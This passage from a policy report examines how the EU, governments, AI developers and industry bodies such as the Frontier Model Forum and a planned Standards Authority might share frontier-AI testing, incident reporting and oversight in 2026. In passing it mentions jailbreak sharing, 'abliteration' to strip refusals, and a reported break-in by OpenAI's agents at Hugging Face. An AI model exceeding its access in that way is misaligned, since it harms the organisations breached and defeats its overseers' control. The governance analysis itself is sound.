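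Canada therefore needs two contacts in Europe, and each has to know when to pass a question to the other. A single European contact point could direct the questions instead, but it would still depend on Paris to answer those about security.

Suppose the Canadian institute then proposes that the Network test several models for attacks on hospitals. The Network has no published voting rule, and the options borrowed from other bodies give very different results:

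- If every member has one vote, the Commission and France have two of the ten. If Germany joined, the European side would have three of 11.
- Under the FAO's system, the Commission would vote on tests of commercial models, and France on anything reserved for national security. The Commission would cast one vote, because France is the only one of the Union's states with a seat, and the total would be nine.
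- If the Union had 27 votes, as it wants in the Council of Europe, it would have 27 of 35 against eight other countries. No group of testing institutes would accept that.

The FAO's system gives the fairest count, but a vote in favour of the test would not give the members a model to test. The Commission can compel access only for the purposes in the Act, and may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers during at least the previous 12 months. A foreign institute that tests models under agreements with such developers might struggle to qualify. The members would probably find it easier to ask the Paris company to lend its model voluntarily, or to start with open-weight models, as they did in 2025.

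### Objections to a seat for the Union

Other members may object that two European seats give Europe too much influence, and they have a point, because the two may not vote independently. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany for voting against the Union's agreed position in an international railway organisation. If the Union's ministers agreed a binding position on a vote in the Network, France would have to follow it, and Europe would in effect cast the same vote twice. This matters little while the Network mainly compares methods, because a second team of testers contributes extra work whatever its politics. Having the Union and France alternate votes would be worth the trouble once members start making binding decisions.

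Alternation has its own drawback, because the Union and its member states must agree before each vote on which of them has the power to cast it. In 1996 the Court of Justice annulled a decision by the Union's ministers that the member states, rather than the Union, should vote on a fisheries agreement in the FAO. The vote had taken place more than two years earlier. An arrangement for testing AI should settle the division of powers once, in a list of subjects, with a default for anything the list does not cover.

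Slow mandates are a more serious problem. A process that takes weeks is tolerable for a guidance document but too slow for responding to an attack in progress. For the Council of Europe convention, ministers want a role in forming any position "whatever its nature". Informal agreements can need ministers' approval too. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Commission had not obtained that approval.

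The Union can act quickly inside its own territory. The July rules allow the Commission to keep a model off the market as an urgent measure, even before it opens formal proceedings. It needs similar standing authority to deal with other countries. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. Euratom, the Union's sister organisation for atomic energy, joined the international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in 2006. It declared its competence when it joined, and it has no vote in addition to those of its member states. The convention already specifies what a party must report after an accident, so nobody has to negotiate a mandate during an emergency. AI incident alerts could work the same way.

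Technical institutes may also worry about sitting beside a regulator. The Commission can fine a developer with annual turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. If a tester in Singapore finds a fault in that developer's model and describes it at a Network meeting, the Commission may learn of a possible breach of European law, and the developer may become less willing to help Singapore. Under the amending law, some information that the Office collects can be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include enforcement, so the developer could still be fined.

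The Commission could promise to keep its testers separate from the officials who prepare fines, and the members could agree that confidential results from joint tests will not be used as evidence. But since the Office and the Commission are legally the same body, other members would be relying on the Commission to follow its own internal rules. A written agreement would be safer, although the Commission could hardly promise to ignore a serious danger.

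In return, the Network gets a member that can insist on access to models, whereas Britain temporarily lost its early access to American models in September. The AI Office has a legal right to evaluate models on the European market, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. This right is less useful before release, when many safety tests take place, and the Office could not simply share its access with the rest of the Network. Still, its powers make its presence worth some loss of candour from developers, provided that developers can see how the members will use what they are told.

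The objection about security promises has no complete answer. The Union cannot guarantee that its member states will share what their intelligence services know. France can make that promise only for its own services, and nobody in the Network can make it for Poland or Spain. Giving all 27 states a seat would fill the gap but overwhelm a network of ten. More realistically, the Union could state in writing which subjects it cannot cover, and the other members could make separate security agreements with the countries they most need. The other members would then know which gaps remained.

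### September in New York, November in Paris

Two declarations in the autumn of 2026 show how little settled practice there is. On 21 September, the Union signed a leaders' call for control of frontier AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists 20 countries as fellow signatories, including eight member states but not France. The call includes mandatory testing and shared methods for reporting serious incidents, and the Union has its own rules on both. The Union's signature did not commit the 19 member states that had not signed to any action on national security.

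By contrast, the list of participants at the Paris meeting on 9 November included no official representatives of the Union, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, although the UN and the OECD sent theirs. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed the resulting declaration for themselves. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Within the Union, the Commission enforces the rules on both evaluation and risk management.

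Al Bayan gives no reason for the Union's absence. The host may simply not have invited it, and the Union can still sign. The three governments did not break European law merely by signing a political text, but they cannot carry out all of it alone. If the new framework calls for developers' test results in one format and the AI Office wants another, the signatories have no power to change the Office's requirements. A Dutch official who promises to pass on early warnings may also have to get them from the Office first.

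An arrangement needs the Commission's signature to obtain Europe's incident reports, and national governments' signatures to involve their security services. Organisers could avoid repeating the problem by inviting the Commission whenever a text deals with the supervision of commercial models, and by asking each European signatory which promises it can carry out itself.

### Other regional organisations

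The Union was the only regional organisation to sign the September call. Kenya and South Africa signed without the African Union, Singapore without the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates without the Gulf Cooperation Council. This roughly matches the powers each organisation holds.

The African Union has 55 member states and adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but it has no regulator that can fine a developer or require it to hand over a model. Its treaties bind only the countries that ratify them, and its convention on cybersecurity and data protection took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed. ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, and its guide to AI governance is voluntary. The Gulf Cooperation Council has a customs union and requires unanimity for its most important decisions. It is a full member of the Financial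 Action Task Force, so a regional body can hold full membership without the European Union's legal powers. But the Council has no counterpart to the EU's AI Office.

None of the three could meet the FAO's conditions on AI today, because their member states have not transferred the necessary powers. They could still nominate experts, translate tests or forward alerts to countries that have no institute. Associate or observer status would be enough for that work, but their member states would have to make any promises about companies or secrets.

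## Should frontier developers sit beside governments?

Governments depend on frontier developers for most of what they know about frontier models. Britain has one of the most capable testing institutes in the world, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, still had to ask developers what they were seeing in their own research. He pressed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on this in late November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute has told him companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Much of that work happens inside the companies, on models that few outsiders have seen.

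Developers also control the computers that run their models, and they often learn of an incident first because they keep the logs. An arrangement that excludes them will have little to test and will receive many warnings late. But developers have a direct interest in the results, since a bad result can delay a product or draw a regulator's attention.

### Four roles for a company

A developer can sign the same text as governments, as an equal signatory, but it may gain nothing else by signing.

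A developer with non-voting membership would have a permanent place, receive papers and join technical groups, while governments made the decisions. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has worked this way for decades. Hundreds of companies pay to belong and help write its technical standards, but only states vote at the conferences that set its policy and budget.

A contract partner negotiates with one government about what it will provide and on what terms. A reporting party supplies information, voluntarily or because a law requires it, and has no seat.

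One company can hold several of these roles. Microsoft has signed the Paris Call, agreed to let the US government test its models, and filed a public report with the OECD.

None of the four roles includes a vote. The International Labour Organization gives votes to private interests. Each country sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The workers' delegate is there partly to balance the employers'. AI developers have no natural counterweight, so an arrangement that gave them votes would have to create one.

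### Who signed the Paris Call

Six governments signed on 9 November 2026: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society bodies also signed: LawZero (founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri (a French foreign-policy institute). The Prime Minister of Canada published this list.

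The longer Dutch list of governments now looks wrong about Japan, and so does Global News, which counted Japan among the endorsers. Japan took part in the meeting but declined to endorse the text, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the next day that the government should not prejudge any particular approach. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions an offer of expertise from Britain's institute but no signature.

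The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists seven companies among the participants, alongside non-signatories such as the US Treasury secretary, the UN and the OECD. Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia signed but are not on the list.

The ten companies are a mixed group. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, for example, and Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google and Meta did not sign. xAI, Amazon and all Chinese developers are also missing from the list. Any of them could still join, since the Call has no entry test.

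### What each group promised

| Group | Testing | Incidents | Other promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk; non-sensitive findings in a standard format; a shared public repository | Early warning and timely sharing; agreement on how to classify incidents; a study of whether a new mechanism would help | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
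| Developers | Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks; support for independent evaluation "where appropriate" | No separate promise | Means to shut models down; work on internal governance with independent oversight |
| Governments | No separate promise | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Recognition that the law should clarify who answers for large-scale harm |
| Civil society | No separate promise | No separate promise | None |

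The version from the Government of the Netherlands uses weaker wording for the more demanding commitments. Developers commit to disclosing known risks, but they commit to supporting outside evaluation only when it is appropriate, proportionate and consistent with their existing arrangements. A company that already allows little outside testing could therefore claim to comply. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, which means altering a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. ABC Color reports that governments committed to clarifying liability for large-scale damage, but in the text they only "recognize the need" to do so.

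The shutdown promise is one of the stronger parts because it covers training and use inside the company as well as public products, so it applies to a dangerous model even before release. But it covers only operations the developer controls, and a developer of open-weight models cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

The repository could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The text does not specify who will run it, when it will open or who decides that a finding is sensitive. If each signatory decides for itself, a company can label an embarrassing result sensitive and leave it out, and readers will not know the test took place. Medicine had a similar problem with unpublished drug trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling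 patients. The signatories could likewise require a short entry at the start of every evaluation, even if the result stays secret.

They also want the Network to help make test methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. But only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, have signed the Call, and the companies have no seat in the Network. The Call does not oblige the Network to do this work, though its members may well choose to, since they have already published guidance on much of it.

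### Who would enforce it?

CeSIA, a Paris non-profit that works on AI safety, complained that the Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared risk limit at which every developer would have to stop. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that voluntary promises fail when no regulator follows them up.

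In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, written before the Paris meeting, CeSIA said it would prefer a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. This body would set common red lines for AI and verify that developers respected them.

The critics are right about the text. It names no inspector, sets no penalty, and has no procedure for removing a signatory that breaks its commitments. The French and Dutch copies list verification among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian copy leaves it out, and none of the three specifies who would do it.

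Emmanuel Macron defends the meeting by saying it secured commitments from everyone on independent assessment, incident alerts and developer accountability (translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). According to ABC Color, the French presidency also presents the Call as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That is true only in a narrow sense, because 16 companies had already made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the Paris text cites them. The newer feature is that governments and developers put their names to the same promises.

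Macron used this format in 2018, when he launched another Paris Call, on security in cyberspace, that states, companies and civil-society groups could all sign. The United States did not join until 2021. An open text can therefore attract governments that first stayed out, although their signatures don't show that anyone behaved differently.

The best reply to the critics is that the text places developers under the oversight of national authorities. The European Commission can already enforce the EU's AI Act in Finland, France and the Netherlands, but Canadian or Bahraini officials would need a domestic law to do anything similar. A company that withholds information may therefore face consequences in some signatories' territories but not in others.

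### Testing under contract

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Avcıoğlu (2026) reports that the agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release and to do research with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Google DeepMind and xAI were therefore willing to let a government examine their models, although they did not sign the Paris Call. They may have preferred a private deal with their own government to a public promise alongside several others, though this explanation fits DeepMind less well because it is based in London.

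The centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. It announced this figure together with the new agreements, so the figure mostly reflects earlier work and cannot be used to judge what those agreements achieved. The figure is also hard to compare with other counts, because an afternoon's benchmark and a month of expert attacks might each count as one evaluation.

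The access matters more than the count. According to Avcıoğlu, developers frequently give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Nobody has offered such access to the Paris signatories as a group. Contracts suit this kind of access because they can specify which staff may use a model, on which computers and for what purpose, and because a company that distrusts one government can decline to share its models with it.

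They can also get faults fixed. In 2025 the centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, and found two security flaws that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, though it received no seat on any government body in return.

The main weakness of contracts between governments and developers is that outsiders learn only what the two sides decide to publish. These contracts need not be completely secret, since the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. But a company that can withdraw has bargaining power over the scope and timing of tests, and a government may accept a narrower test to avoid losing access. This influence is harder to see than a vote. Members of a shared arrangement could limit it by publishing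 a standard contract and using the same terms for every developer.

### Reporting in public

The OECD framework requires much less of governments. Any organisation that develops advanced AI systems may fill in a questionnaire on how it applies the G7's Hiroshima code, which contains 11 recommended actions. The questions include how the organisation identifies risks, whether outsiders test its systems and how it handles incidents. The OECD then publishes the answers.

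Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, a large group of Japanese companies, and a preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not report. The range of participants shows how open the framework is, but being on the list is not evidence that an organisation is important or careful.

Nobody audits the answers, and a developer that says it uses outside testers does not have to produce their reports. The answers are still useful because journalists and researchers can hold a company to its public statements, and a false statement may break consumer-protection or securities law in some countries. But someone outside the OECD first has to notice that the statement is false.

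Japan favours this route. It led the creation of the Hiroshima process in 2023, and its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Paris meeting that she would urge other countries to make effective use of it (ASCII.jp reproduces her statement). Governments can take part without accepting a new text, and companies can do so without giving anyone a model. This makes it easier for the framework to attract participants, but they commit to very little by joining.

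### Does a seat buy candour?

Supporters of admitting developers argue that a company will be more candid as a member because it will know the testers personally, have some say in how they use its information, and have something to lose if it lies.

The last part of this argument can be made more exact. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company *c*, in lost sales and bad publicity. If it stays silent, the other members discover the incident with probability *p*, and the company then loses something worth *S*. A company that cares only about money will report when

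*c* < *p* × *S*

If reporting costs €10 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, *S* must be worth more than €50 million for the threat of losing the seat to outweigh the cost of reporting. A seat on a body that discusses test methods is surely worth less than that to most developers. A seat that brought early warnings of attacks might be worth more, but an arrangement should be most reluctant to withdraw those warnings. The threat also works only if the members have a procedure for taking the seat away, and the Paris Call has none.

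A fine can have the same effect. In this example, €60 million would be enough, which is a fifth of the €300 million that the Commission could fine a developer with turnover of €10 billion. Whistleblower channels raise *p*. Confidential reporting lowers *c* and may be the cheapest of the three measures.

American aviation offers good evidence on confidentiality. In the 1970s the aviation regulator set up a scheme for pilots and others to report safety problems, but it soon handed the reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes the names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The scheme has collected well over a million reports without giving pilots a vote on aviation rules.

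The comparison between individual pilots and a company with lawyers and shareholders isn't exact, but it suggests that people report when a report is unlikely to hurt them. An arrangement can give developers this protection without giving them a seat beside governments. Joint work can create the personal contact that makes engineers frank, as it seems to have done between OpenAI and CAISI.

### Which decisions can a developer share in?

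The objection to giving developers a seat is that it would give them influence over the tests. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* made a related complaint about the European Commission's plans for lighter AI rules, arguing that providers would be able to exempt their own systems and would therefore be judges in their own case.

Small technical choices in a test can decide whether a model triggers an alarm. For example, members might agree to raise an alarm at a 50% success rate, then test a model that breaks into a mock company network in 10% of attempts. If testers count single attempts, the model is well below the threshold. If they measure how often it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts, the rate is about 65% (one minus 0.9 to the power of ten), which triggers the alarm. A developer that votes on the number of attempts is therefore voting on its own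 model's result, even if nobody mentions the model.

Access to test questions is another form of influence. In 2024 OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to produce 300 difficult mathematics problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Outsiders learned of the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and nobody showed that OpenAI had broken the agreement. But the arrangement damaged confidence in the score, and testing o3 on questions OpenAI had never seen would have prevented much of the suspicion.

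Developers still know things that testers need, such as which tools a model works best with and why a test environment has failed. Medicine uses this kind of knowledge through the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes guidelines on testing new drugs and whose founding members included regulators and drug-industry associations. Company experts help draft the guidelines, and the associations take part in the agreement on technical content, but only the regulators adopt the final version. Each regulator also decides for itself whether a drug goes on sale. The industry's seats belong to associations, so no single company can defend its own product there. Critics have nevertheless complained about the industry's influence.

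An AI arrangement could divide the work in a similar way:

| Decision | The developer's part |
|---|---|
| Layout of test reports and incident forms | Full say |
| Safe technical access for outside testers | Full say over the method, but not over whether access happens |
| General test methods | Helps draft; governments adopt |
| Secret tasks, number of attempts and danger thresholds | Comments on general principles; no vote |
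| Seriousness at which an incident becomes reportable | Comments; no vote |
| Result for its own model | May correct factual errors before a deadline |
| Result for a rival's model | None |
| Publication | May ask testers to remove trade secrets and dangerous details; cannot change the conclusion |

Requiring a company to leave the room when its own model is discussed would not be enough. All developers may prefer a high threshold, whichever model is under discussion, and a company may be happy to see a competitor fail. The table therefore excludes all developers from anything involving thresholds or rivals' results.

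The US standards agency, NIST, already involves companies in drafting. Members join its AI consortium by signing a research agreement, and the consortium's six task groups cover subjects such as evaluation methods and standard templates for describing models. According to NIST, one group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then go to the private bodies that normally set them. Competing companies can therefore work on methods alongside universities and evaluators without any of them ruling on a particular model.

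On balance, developers should join work on methods as non-voting members, take part in testing their models under contract, and report incidents. They can also sign declarations without harm, provided nobody treats a signature as verification.

### Evaluators, critics and governments with a stake

The Paris signatories want "qualified independent evaluators" but do not say who will choose or pay them. If the developer does both, it may not rehire an evaluator who writes a harsh report.

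Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

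An AI arrangement could charge every developer a fee and use the money to pay evaluators whom the members assign. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few groups can test a frontier model and measuring emissions is simpler than judging whether a model is dangerous. Even so, choosing randomly among three qualified teams would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. Evaluators would need access to the models and test methods, but giving them a vote on admission or funding would let them decide on their own contracts.

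The job of civil-society groups is to watch both the companies and the governments. The Paris Call gives its four civil-society signatories no role of their own. Observer status would be more useful to them than a signature if it included the right to see which evaluations had taken place, ask why a result was missing, and publish the reply. They could do this without seeing the dangerous details.

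The same group may want to be both evaluator and critic. CeSIA's director is also an official evaluator for the EU's AI Office from 2026 to 2028, in a consortium that works on the risk of harmful manipulation (Segerie (2026), in *CV Segerie 2026*). This overlap is understandable, since the people who worry most about AI risks are often the ones who know how to test for them. But a group with such a contract should disclose it when commenting on the contracting body, and should not help decide who gets the next contract.

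Governments have conflicts of interest as well. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before the two signed the Paris Call, according to Global News. If Canada's institute tested a Cohere model, it would be judging a company its own government had invested in. The US CAISI tests American models for a government that also wants American AI to sell abroad. When a government has invested in a developer whose model its institute tests, members could have another country's institute repeat the test and publish both scores.

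## Who gets into the safety bodies that developers run themselves?

AI developers also run their own safety bodies and decide who may join them. The oldest is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the same six companies as members.

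### The Forum's entry test

The Frontier Model Forum asks candidates for evidence of frontier capability and a record of safety, and for a promise to contribute.

To meet the Forum's capability requirement, a company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. This excludes universities, independent evaluators and most companies that only use other people's models, which is reasonable for a group that discusses flaws in its members' own products. But the Forum publishes no threshold, such as a benchmark score, so a developer slightly behind the leaders cannot know whether it qualifies. xAI trains frontier models but is not one of the six members, and outsiders cannot tell whether the Forum refused it or it chose not to apply.

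To meet the safety-record requirement, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society. It must publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It also needs a review process that could delay or suspend a release. This last condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the company does not have to show that it has ever held a model back. Nor does the condition exclude companies that release open-weight models, such as Meta.

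These conditions mostly concern a company's procedures, and a company with good procedures can still lose control of a model. OpenAI was already a member when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The published criteria don't provide for checking members after they join or for removing them.

Members must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years. The Forum does not publish the amount. A long commitment discourages companies from joining just to learn what the others know, but it is harder for a start-up to meet than for Amazon.

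The Forum does not say who judges the evidence. Candidates apply by email, and the Forum publishes no deadline for a reply and offers no right of appeal. If the existing members decide, a candidate's competitors would judge its technology and conduct, and might see confidential details of its safety reviews. An independent panel could instead examine the evidence and tell members only whether the candidate had passed.

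### What the six tell one another

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous new capabilities. For example, a member that finds a prompt that defeats its model's refusals can send it to the others, who try it on their own models and repair any that fail. Members may use what they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as detecting attacks, building tests and preparing for incidents.

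The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared this information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that it has helped them make their models safer. They have also used it to write guidance on prompts about biology and hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. The update doesn't give the number of warnings, the typical delay between discovery and warning, or any example of an attack that sharing prevented, so outsiders have only the members' word that the system works. The Forum could publish counts for each category without helping an attacker.

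It also planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this, and on ways to share with governments.

The May brief argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from incident reports to authorities, because companies would say less if a frank remark to other developers could trigger a legal duty to report. NASA's confidential scheme for pilots gives this argument some support. The Forum also thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than compulsory reporting. That is harder to accept while its own channel has only six participants, because governments and possible victims may never hear about a near miss. Its members are also among the companies that a broad reporting duty would bind.

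### How a public regulator became a private plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body under federal oversight. The body would choose benchmarks and a threshold score. Any organisation whose model reached that score would count as a frontier lab, regardless of its country or whether it published the model's weights. Models below the threshold would be exempt.

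At first, the labs would voluntarily lend their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money, but the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

This rule is more open than the Forum's, because qualifying would depend on a score. The choice of benchmarks would still matter a great deal, and Hassabis expected the labs to advise on the early tests. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret.

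*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the idea quickly gained support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and even David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, saw merit in it. Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026).

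Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year, and the White House considered a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public agency that oversees US financial markets. The government's plan then stalled. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest account in the Chinese press, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further.

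The three companies now plan to do without government oversight. Their Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should keep promises they have already made, and certify auditors. The planners have not decided whether it should test models itself, because CAISI already does. Some of them doubt that CAISI has the resources.

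Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation non-profit METR, is on a list of possible scientific advisers, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on it. If she took the post, she would need to stay out of decisions about certifying her own organisation and its competitors.

The founders had not settled the membership rules in September. 李 reports that the Authority is not expected to evaluate models from Meta and many open-weight developers at first, but that its standards could cover those models later if they become capable enough. Being left out of the first round of evaluations does not bar these developers from joining, but the founders would already have written the first standards by the time a later member joined.

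OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 28 September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described the body as a plan and said the founders hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is safest to treat it as planned until they publish a charter or name a chief executive.

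### The "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez is chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with all three founders. On 13 September he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules, but objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing them. Two days later he told an investment summit in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

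A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up the market. Writing a safety standard involves none of these, but developers were also discussing a slowdown. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to develop frontier models more slowly. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, may forbid that.

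The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies discuss. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that warnings about flaws in AI models could be treated the same way, but that discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development comes much closer to collusion.

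A developer therefore takes little legal risk by sending a rival a jailbreak, but much more by revealing when its next model will come out. A common standard is harder to classify. If the members agree not to release a model until it passes a certain test, they may prevent a disaster, but they may also delay a competitor's product. Some of the Forum's exchanges carry a similar risk, because a developer that warns of a dangerous capability in an unreleased model also shows rivals how good that model is.

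The founders have differed on whether they need an antitrust waiver. Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one if the three companies only talked about safety (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

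Hassabis's proposal has the best available answer to the problem of exclusion. It would admit anyone with a good enough model and exempt everyone below the threshold, which would spare smaller companies a serious compliance cost. If a review and an audit cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. But the exemption would not give the smaller company any say in rules that will bind it once its models reach the threshold, and its customers might come to prefer models that the Authority had approved. Gomez is right about who would write the rules, though he has an obvious commercial interest in making this complaint.

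Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption from competition law. Regulation can keep new competitors out, and an exemption would stop the authorities from intervening. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's competition division, says that legitimate safety work does not need an exemption. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern.

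Companies still have little official guidance. The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Even favorable guidance would only show how the authorities intend to enforce the law, and a competitor could still sue.

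### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by them. The companies planning the Standards Authority also cite FINRA, but have dropped the features that make it a regulator.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
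| Who has to take part? | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Nobody at first; later, any developer releasing a frontier model in the US | Nobody |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Under discussion |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once tests are compulsory | None announced |

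The law requires brokers to join FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models. Compulsory membership also protects applicants. FINRA must follow published rules when considering them, and a broker that it rejects can appeal to the SEC. Under a similar arrangement, someone like Gomez could complain to a public agency if a body run by his competitors treated him unfairly.

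FINRA's history partly supports the founders, because it shows that a voluntary body can grow into a real regulator. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began in 1939 with voluntary membership. Members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so brokers had a strong commercial reason to join. In 1983 Congress required most of the remaining brokers to join. But the SEC supervised the association from the start, whereas the Standards Authority has no supervisor. It also has no comparable benefit to withhold from outsiders, though insurers or large customers could create one by insisting on its approval.

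Public supervision can also help companies defend themselves against competition suits. In 2007 the US Supreme Court rejected such a suit against investment banks, largely because the SEC already regulated the conduct in question. The three companies have probably given up their best chance of a similar defence by going ahead without the government.

Even FINRA's powers do not guarantee that it will be strict. It gained the power to label risky brokers "restricted" but labeled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it is not neutral. A former enforcement chief has also complained that FINRA's fines are too low.

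Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that AI companies should not fund whoever defines what counts as safe. The companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment, and separate institutions would evaluate the models. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats. The standards would then be easier for foreigners and critics to accept, but someone other than the companies would have to pay for writing them.

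### Over a hundred members and a queue

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after the break-in at Hugging Face. Its members develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Tech.eu counts more than 100 companies on the alliance's website, including Hugging Face, Mistral, Microsoft, Adobe and Dell. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not among them.

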